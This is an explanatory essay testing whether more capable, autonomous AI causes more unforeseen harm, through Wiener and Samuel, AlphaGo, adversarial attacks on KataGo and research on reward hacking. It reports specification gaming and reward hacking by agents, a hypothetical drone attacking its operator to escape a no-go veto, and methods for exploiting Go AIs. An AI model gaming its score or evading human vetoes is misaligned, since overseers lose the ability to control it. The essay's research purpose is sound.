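# Do smarter, more autonomous machines cause more unexpected harm?

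## The claim and how a case can test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people need intelligence for, such as playing games, driving or writing software. Almost from its beginning, some of the people closest to the field have worried that a machine that can find good moves its makers would never have found may find harmful ones in the same way. The claim is that the more capable a machine is, and the more it does on its own, the more harm it will cause that the people responsible for it did not expect.

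Capability here means how well a machine achieves goals across a range of tasks, and "smarter" means only "more capable". Autonomy means how much a machine does without a person approving each step. The two tend to rise together because people hand more work to machines that do it well, but they are separate properties. A thermostat runs all winter without anyone's approval but can do almost nothing. A strong chess program that only suggests moves to a human player is very capable within chess but has almost no autonomy.

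Behind the claim stands an argument in four steps:

1. More capable machines choose actions that people do not anticipate.
2. Some of those actions do harm.
3. People trust capable machines with more work and more access, and check them less.
4. So unforeseen harm grows.

The third step is about people's habits, so it is easy to overlook in a debate about machines. The fourth does not follow logically from the others, because a machine that surprises its makers more often may also make fewer mistakes, and that reduction could outweigh everything else. The claim therefore depends on the size of each effect, which has to be checked against evidence.

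### Wiener's warning

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, traces such warnings to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. He first stated the claim in full in a May 1960 article in *Science*, adapted from a lecture of the previous December.

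In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and so may be both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that machines cannot be original because nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. He also thought people were wrong to take comfort from this belief, which they supposed meant that a machine would always remain open to human interference.

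Wiener's evidence came from IBM's checkers programs. The crudest kind of game program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that works can use it forever. A learning program also reviews past games, calculates which weights would have fitted the wins best, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. He saw originality in its tactics and in how it weighted its strategy, and concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

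Wiener's next argument is about time, and he said explicitly that it applies even to machines that do not exceed human intelligence in any way. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But if a machine finishes its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, criticism comes too late to matter. He compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because his nerves do not report where his limbs are. An off switch is little use to an overseer who cannot tell when to press it.

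In the article's best-known example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine meant for nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener therefore argues that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

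Wiener also drew a comparison with slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave to be intelligent, and therefore useful, but also obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener thought clever Greek slaves must often have managed their duller Roman masters. This is the boldest passage in the article and the least supported. The comparison is weak because a Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, while the checkers program had only a list of weights.

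So the article combines several dangers that need separate evidence. A machine needs some capability to find an unexpected strategy, but speed and badly chosen goals can cause harm without it. The bottle factory would ruin its owner even if it had no intelligence. If most real accidents resemble the bottle factory, then making machines smarter does not cause them.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist behind the checkers program, disliked how Wiener had used it and published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his main argument. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", Samuel wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary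 intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer set. The version reprinted by Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past scares about technology, includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the line about nothing coming out.

Samuel held this view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), reviewing an older Wiener paper at a mathematician's request, still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and of people who blame the computer for human failings.

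The quarrel is worth following because both men were arguing about one program, which Samuel had described in detail the year before. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who wrote its program. The program looked several moves ahead, scored the boards it could reach, and assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. Samuel supplied 38 of these, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not supply the weights, or even say which features were good and which were bad.

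The program found those weights by playing itself. One copy, Alpha, compared its earlier score for a board with the score it now got by looking ahead, and changed its weights to shrink the gap. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights and they played again. The weights were unstable in the first series of 28 games. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at one time or another, and two of them dropped from the top of the list and later came back with their signs reversed. The second series was steadier. The program became a better-than-average player but never learned to play conventionally. Its openings were weak and its middle game was good, and after 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

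Samuel was right that the program's goal came from him. The learning process could not change one term in the score, the count of pieces relative to the opponent's, because that term defined which game the program was playing. Samuel noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and could only learn to get better at losing its pieces. In a footnote, he also described a way the learning could go wrong. Alpha's method favoured weights that made earlier scores agree with later ones, and a program could achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, whose number never changes. The compulsory piece count prevented this failure, which people now call specification gaming, meeting the letter of a scoring rule (the measurable target a machine is told to maximise) while missing its purpose.

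Wiener had the stronger argument about foresight. A few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, he conceded that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but argued that this did not mean the designer had foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble winning, but the machine beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was no checkers expert and that, with some instruction and practice, he learned to beat his program again.

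"Put in" can mean that the programmer's choices caused something, or that the programmer foresaw it. Samuel's sentence is true only in the first sense, and the claim about unforeseen harm depends only on the second. Even the first sense is less comforting than Samuel thought. In an essay drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949 and quoted by Pessimists Archive, Wiener worried that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The give-away checkers program is such a machine. It gets steadily better at losing, though it has no will and does only what its programmer specified.

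### Who is surprised, and who should have known

An event is a surprise if a named observer had given it a low probability, so the same event can surprise one observer and not another. Samuel's checkers program surprised Samuel, a modest player, but was much less likely to surprise a master. In 1966 it played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight, according to an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. When people say a machine did something nobody expected, they usually mean that nobody present expected it, and few of those present may have been experts. An observer can also be surprised by a move but not by the win it leads to, a state of mind called Vingean uncertainty.

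Unforeseen harm is harm that the people responsible did not expect, whether or not they could have. Foreseeable harm is harm that a careful person would have expected with the information then available. An accident can be both. Wiener's factory owner did not expect bankruptcy, but any accountant would have asked what would happen when the warehouse filled up. The distinction affects the remedy, because when unforeseen harm was foreseeable, more care would have prevented it without changing the machine. The harder version of the claim concerns harm that careful people would also have missed, because the machine reached its goal in a way they had no reason to consider.

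### Counting the harm

Whether unforeseen harm grows depends on several quantities that can move in opposite directions, so it helps to write them down. Call an action unchecked if it takes effect before any person or safeguard reviews it. Then, over any period:

*expected unforeseen harm = unchecked actions × chance that an action is harmful in an unanticipated way × chance that no safeguard stops it × average severity*

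The safeguards in the third factor are those that work after the fact, as when a bank reverses a transfer or an administrator restores a deleted file before anyone misses it. The formula is true by definition, provided the third factor is the share of harmful actions whose harm gets through and the fourth is the average severity of those actions. It holds whether or not errors are independent of each other, so the result doesn't show whether they are. A thousand copies of one program with a shared flaw can have the same expected harm as a thousand programs with a different flaw each, but the harm from the copies can occur all at once.

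Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which every harm counts as one unit of severity.

| | Unchecked actions | Chance of unanticipated harm | Share stopped | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 |
| Newer machine | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 50 |

The newer machine makes a tenth as many errors per action as the older one, but it causes fifty times the harm because it takes a hundred times as many actions and its errors get past the safeguards five times as often. If it did the older machine's job with the older machine's safeguards, it would cause 0.1 harms on average. If it took a million actions and the safeguards still stopped 90% of its errors, it would cause 10. If the safeguards stopped only half, its error rate would have to fall to 1 in 500,000, one five-hundredth of the older machine's, to bring the harms down to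 one.

The same table also shows that harm per action halved, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. If people used to do the other 990,000 actions themselves and caused harm more often than the machines do, then handing over the work reduced total harm, even though machine-caused harms rose from 1 to 50. A rising number of AI accidents is therefore weak evidence by itself. To interpret it, we also need to know how many actions the machines took and how often whoever did the work before caused harm.

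Autonomy mainly affects the first factor, as does the access a machine has while it acts. Together, autonomy and access make up the machine's exposure. The effect of capability is harder to determine. A more capable machine makes fewer plain mistakes, which lowers the second factor, but it also finds more strategies its makers never considered, which may raise it. People give it access to more important things, which increases severity. It may be better at noticing its own errors, or at getting past a safeguard that blocks its goal. There is no general reason to expect these effects to add up to an increase in unexpected harm.

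### What to ask of a case

An incident becomes evidence for or against the claim when someone can answer these questions about it:

- How capable was the machine, and how autonomous?
- Whom did it surprise, and with what?
- What harm followed, and to whom?
- What would a weaker machine have done in its place, and what would the same machine have done under closer checking?

The last question is the most useful because it separates capability from autonomy. If a less capable program with the same freedom would have caused the same damage, capability was not the problem. Autonomy was the problem if the same program would have been harmless with a person approving each step. Usually nobody ran either comparison, so the answer is a judgement that may be well or poorly supported.

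Samuel's checkers program is an easy first test. It played one game capably, changed its own weights for hours without human approval, and surprised Samuel. The only harm was some lost games. A weaker version would not have surprised him, and closer checking would have made little difference, since he could already restore earlier weights by hand. The argument's first step, from capability and autonomy to surprise, holds here, but its second, from surprise to serious harm, fails because the program could affect nothing beyond the game.

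Before any of these questions, we need to check whether the event happened as reported. Samuel's program is also a warning here. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the nation's foremost players. According to Schaeffer's account on the University of Alberta page, Nealey's tournament record never justified that description. The game was a draw until Nealey gave up the defence of his back rank. The program later blundered too, but Nealey missed it. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program still could not outplay masters. Magazines and books nevertheless went on reporting that computers had become unbeatable at checkers. In 1992, when Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding body why it had refused to fund his checkers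 research, the official wondered whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

A more recent story spread further in a few days. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted the original wording of the society's summary on his website. It described a simulated test in which a drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. According to the summary, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it treated each "no-go" as an obstacle and attacked the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the trainers then took points off for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication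 tower that carried the operator's orders.

No such test took place, though the story closely fits the claim, with a points system that misses its purpose and a machine clever enough to find the gap twice. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), the society stated in a notice added on 2 June that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners may have run, but with the original source withdrawn, it found no evidence for the incident.

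A thought experiment can show that an outcome is coherent, but not that a machine would produce it, because a person wrote the ending. The questions above can't be answered for Hamilton's drone, because it had no level of capability, nobody was watching it to be surprised, and there is no weaker drone to compare it with. Hamilton defended the scenario by saying that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome". He may be right. In 1960 Wiener, also without running an experiment, had thought it plausible that a machine could win its war game and lose the country.

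## AlphaGo's move 37: surprising moves, predictable results

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. The game has too many positions for a computer to search them all, and the best programs still played like amateurs long after machines had overtaken people at chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul.

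Unlike Samuel's checkers program, which had surprised a modest player, AlphaGo surprised some of the best players in the world with move 37 of the second game. Playing black, it left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, just beneath a lone white stone. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a *Wired* report that the commentators could not even begin to judge the move. "It's not a human move", said Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October. He was baffled for about ten seconds before he saw how the move connected. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer and went on to lose. Lee later said of the move, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative".

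### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan. It combined two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, with a search through the moves that could follow. DeepMind strengthened this version before the Seoul match.

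The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, and its first choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, DeepMind first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against its own earlier versions. The only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy then played itself millions of times, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each game.

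During a match, AlphaGo simulates many continuations. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q + c × P / (1 + N)*

where *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *c* is the same for every move in the position. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game. At the end it plays the move it has tried most often.

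Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.3 and another 0.0001, and the two look equally good so far. After the search has tried the likelier move about 3,000 times, that move's bonus falls below the other's, and the search tries the less likely move. If the results are good, that move's *Q* rises and the search keeps returning to it. The moves humans usually play therefore determine where AlphaGo looks first, but the simulated results can lead it to choose a different move.

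After the match, Google reported that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. Dean explains that this number came from the policy network, a program that imitates strong online players, and not from a poll of professionals. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability *p* as log₂(1/*p*) bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. Move 37 comes to 13.3 bits, slightly more than 13 heads in a row. With 36 stones played, about 325 points on the board were empty, so someone choosing an empty point at random would have been roughly thirty times as likely to pick that one as a human player was by the network's estimate. Players had apparently learned to avoid the move, rather than never having thought of it.

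### Vingean uncertainty

The novelist Vernor Vinge complained that writers get stuck whenever they try to imagine an intelligence greater than their own. According to the argument named after him, if you could predict what AlphaGo would play in every position, you could play those moves against Lee and do as well as AlphaGo did. So if you can't play that well, you can't predict all of its moves. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, makes the same argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

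You can be unsure which moves AlphaGo will play and still be fairly confident that it will win. Suppose a second program picks each move at random, using the probabilities you assign to AlphaGo's possible moves. Your forecast for any single turn is the same for both programs, but you would still bet on AlphaGo to win and the random program to lose. If the random program plays a move that you thought was bad, it probably is bad, but if AlphaGo plays it, you have probably missed something.

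That confidence needs evidence, usually a record of wins, and when the match began in March 2016, AlphaGo had beaten only one professional, Fan Hui. AlphaGo won four of the five games, "to everyone's surprise, including ours", Google wrote. So its makers had not confidently predicted the result either. They knew it would play to win, but they learned how well it would do only from the match. Vingean uncertainty better describes someone watching a later Go program, after years of machine victories, than it describes DeepMind before the first game.

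### What Yampolskiy proved

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the argument into an impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even when they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility".

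The conclusion is much stronger than the proof supports. A person who can't predict every decision may still predict most of them, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can beat chance. More importantly, safety requires only that no action be of a harmful kind, not that every action be predicted. DeepMind's staff didn't know where AlphaGo would place its next stone, but they knew it would be on the board because the program chose only among legal moves. If we replace "smarter" with "better at Go", the proof applies in full to AlphaGo, yet AlphaGo was harmless.

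Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, under which no method can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But someone who writes a particular program and restricts what it can do may well be able to prove that the restriction holds, because that proof doesn't have to work for all programs.

People can also predict what a system will do by running a copy of it. Anyone with the software could have forecast move 37 by giving a second AlphaGo the same position, even without knowing how to play Go. Yampolskiy could reply that the theorem about unaided people still holds, because the person and the copy together are as capable as AlphaGo, but developers normally have a copy. The copy might have chosen a different move. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, asked how much chance affected the choice, and one version that Silver and colleagues described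 spread its search over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs that were not synchronized, so small differences in timing might have changed the move. A copy also predicts only what happens in the situations someone gives it. In Go everyone can see the position, but in most other work nobody can list the situations in advance.

The argument has more force when people have to judge an action by its consequences. Arbital's entry calls a system cognitively uncontainable when people can't anticipate all the strategies open to it. A strongly uncontainable system relies on facts people lack, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century. A person who has to approve such a plan can't tell whether it is good or harmful. Move 37 was not strongly uncontainable, since Fan needed only ten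 seconds to recognise it as a good move.

A machine doesn't have to be smarter than people to be uncontainable. According to Arbital, a system that is worse than people overall can still be unpredictable if it searches options they rarely consider, and most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the machine therefore can't be right in general. A program that plays Go at random is another counterexample, because it is very hard to predict but plays badly.

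### Why the surprise did no harm

AlphaGo could only play Go, and its scoring rule covered everything anyone wanted from it, so an unforeseen way of winning was still a win. In the formula for expected harm, the chance that an action would hurt someone was practically zero, and greater skill could not raise it. A weaker AlphaGo would have surprised fewer people and lost more games. Closer checking might even have made the result worse, because a professional who could veto each move could easily have vetoed move 37.

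Predicting the score is not enough when actions have effects that the score leaves out. Say a delivery firm tells a program to minimise delivery times, and the program finds a route that no dispatcher had considered. The route may make clever use of one-way streets, or it may send forty vans an hour past a primary school. The dispatcher can be confident that the parcels will arrive sooner without knowing which it does. Years of complaints would have revealed the side effects of the old routes, but a new route has no such history. A program that is better at finding unfamiliar solutions therefore also gives people more solutions whose side effects they don't know.

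An article in The Conversation, published in the month of the match, argued from move 37 that a trading AI would find profitable methods no trader knew, and that some of them might amount to price manipulation. The article also called it "farcical" to think that people could manage the worst behaviour of machines whose ordinary behaviour they can't imagine. This goes too far, because a limit on what a program may do can work even if nobody has guessed its strategy. The worry about trading is still reasonable, but it depends on a score that counts profit and ignores the law, as well as on a machine good enough to exploit that omission.

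### Move 78

DeepMind had a less welcome surprise in game four. According to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*, AlphaGo was about ten points ahead when Lee turned the game with move 78. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives that move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37, and says it was nicknamed "God's Touch". AlphaGo then played a series of poor moves and resigned.

Some commentators blamed the tree search, and the selection formula shows how it could have failed. A reply with a tiny *P* gets almost no simulations until the search has run thousands on more likely replies, and a few moves deeper in the tree it may get none. AlphaGo's search found its own move 37 despite a low probability, but it may not have overcome the same low probability in time to prepare for Lee's move. Judged by these probabilities, Lee's move was as surprising as AlphaGo's, though he lost the match.

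### Beating KataGo by playing badly

AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, so it may have been only a little better than him. KataGo, a free program that also learns by playing itself, is far stronger than any person. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. 강 (2026) also reports in the Korean newspaper article *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost the first game heavily after an unexpected early move.

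Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to train an adversary that could beat KataGo by finding its weaknesses. The adversary started from random play and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones. It had no access to KataGo's internal numbers, but during its own search it could run a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move.

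The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without tree search. It took 0.13% as much computing to train as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the official computer rules gave the adversary more points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

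The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training took. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against it at ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware.

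The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving a KataGo bot a head start of nine stones, whereas Shin had needed a head start of two.

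KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against the new KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. One consisted of nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning trick and KataGo then practised against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the original design had caused the blindness to rings. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence.

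| Program | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and practice | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks still used rings, with variations in shape that a human defender would hardly notice. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

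The defences helped. KataGo quickly learned to beat any attacker that stayed the same, usually more than 95% of the time, and new attacks on the defended versions generally needed more computing per win. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of this training would make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical. Nobody had achieved this by 2024, even though Go has fixed rules and KataGo already outplayed everyone.

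This doesn't mean that a weaker KataGo would have been safer. Early versions had weaknesses too, and they also lost to ordinary good play. As KataGo got stronger, most of the ways to beat it disappeared, but a few that nobody suspected remained. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these flaws before them. They had expected some weakness, because perfect play at Go is unattainable, but no one could have predicted that it would involve rings.

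KataGo's high average skill justifies betting on it against the next person who tries to play good Go, since nearly all its past opponents were doing that. But it doesn't limit how badly KataGo can play in a position it has rarely met, and an opponent looking for such a position can create it on purpose. Ordinary matches may not reveal this danger. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that programs for the competitive card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched against each other, but came out 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. However, only one such opponent was trained for each program.

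## Agents that exploit their scoring rule

AlphaGo's score covered everything its makers wanted, but most scoring rules leave something out. A machine that gets better at raising an incomplete score may get worse at the job. Researchers can test this by writing a scoring rule with a known flaw and training increasingly capable agents on that same rule. Nobody approves the agents' individual actions in any run, so capability changes while autonomy stays the same.

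### A racing boat and some falling towers

The best-known flaws in scoring rules were accidental. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by the AI company OpenAI, describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually does more of whatever raises a number called the reward. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

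A much simpler kind of search can produce the same sort of result. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. His program kept the highest-scoring creatures, copied them with random changes, and repeated this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the score was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. Falling turned a tall body's stored energy into speed, so the towers never needed to walk. Sims had to let the creatures settle before scoring began, and the search then produced real walkers.

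The same collection includes results that delighted the researchers. One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep moving after losing the use of a leg. Its program evolved gaits, looking for the fastest one for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought the robot couldn't walk without any foot ever touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. That discovery is useful for a robot with broken legs, but the same gait would have scored just as well if the robot had been carrying a tray of glasses and dropped them.

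Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by the time they published *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. This is usually called reward hacking when the score is a training reward or a test grade. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's move 37. They argue that a very good learning algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight flaw, while a weaker one doesn't find it and stays closer to what the designer wanted.

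That is a small example of smarter machines causing more unexpected harm, but a list of examples can't test the claim, because people collect striking failures and nobody counts the flawed scoring rules that caused no trouble. Sims's program also shows that finding an exploit doesn't require understanding the task. The program contained no knowledge of walking and found its exploit by trying many bodies.

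### The same flaw with stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed scores and recorded how well they did on the true goal. They used four simulations: cars on a highway network; an epidemic with data from Austin, Texas; the Atari game Riverraid; and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. Each simulation had a true goal and at least one flawed score, with nine flawed scores in total.

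They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network. They varied its number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, the true result got worse as the network grew, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

| Simulation | Flaw in the score | True result fell? | Suddenly? |
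|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
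| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Ignores the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, the agent is scored on average speed instead of commuting time. Cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway, and the agent controls some of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, which can raise the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges, all eleven drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other ten drive at 25 metres per second, and the average speed of all eleven rises to 22.7 metres per second. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes before driving its kilometre, the average trip takes about 95 seconds instead of 50.

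In the insulin case, the agent's score measured only the risk of dangerous blood sugar levels, while the true goal was to minimize the expected cost to a patient short of money. Using real prices, Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,219 units. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk further, but the savings on visits didn't cover the cost of the extra insulin.

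Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, longer training first improved the true result and then harmed it. This happened under the same flawed scoring of smooth movement that had done no damage as the network grew. When traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, their score stayed about the same and the true result fell. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the agent better information, and the true result fell slightly.

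The sudden drops are most relevant to unforeseen harm. A team that tested its traffic agent on small neural networks would have seen cars merging smoothly, and would have had no reason from the trend to expect a drop at the next size up. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such failures by comparing each agent's behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted one. In the merging case, the trusted agent's network had a single layer of four artificial neurons. Each detector in their results table did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks.

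These results don't all support the claim equally. The researchers chose the true goal, and a patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's insulin plan. The larger epidemic agent brought in restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, and it did badly on the true goal only because early restrictions are unpopular. The merging example used an unusually bad score, the only one tested that tended to fall when the true result rose. Still, gaming also appeared where the score and the true goal usually rose together. But in Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully, so they passed more checkpoints and earned more of the game's own points.

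### How far to trust a learned score

Developers often train language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text, using scores from another neural network called a reward model. They ask people which of two answers is better and train the reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model learns from a limited number of choices, so it makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to exploit those mistakes. Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

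Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

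They optimised in two ways. One was to have the model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, which gave

*R = d × (α − β × d)*

The other was reinforcement learning, which gave

*R = d × (α − β × log d)*

Here *R* is the true reward, set to zero at the start, and *d* measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. The true reward rises faster at first when α is larger and starts to fall sooner when β is larger.

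In another invented example, α = 1 and β = 0.2. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The reward falls back to zero when *d* is 5, and beyond that the model does worse than it did before any optimisation. Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

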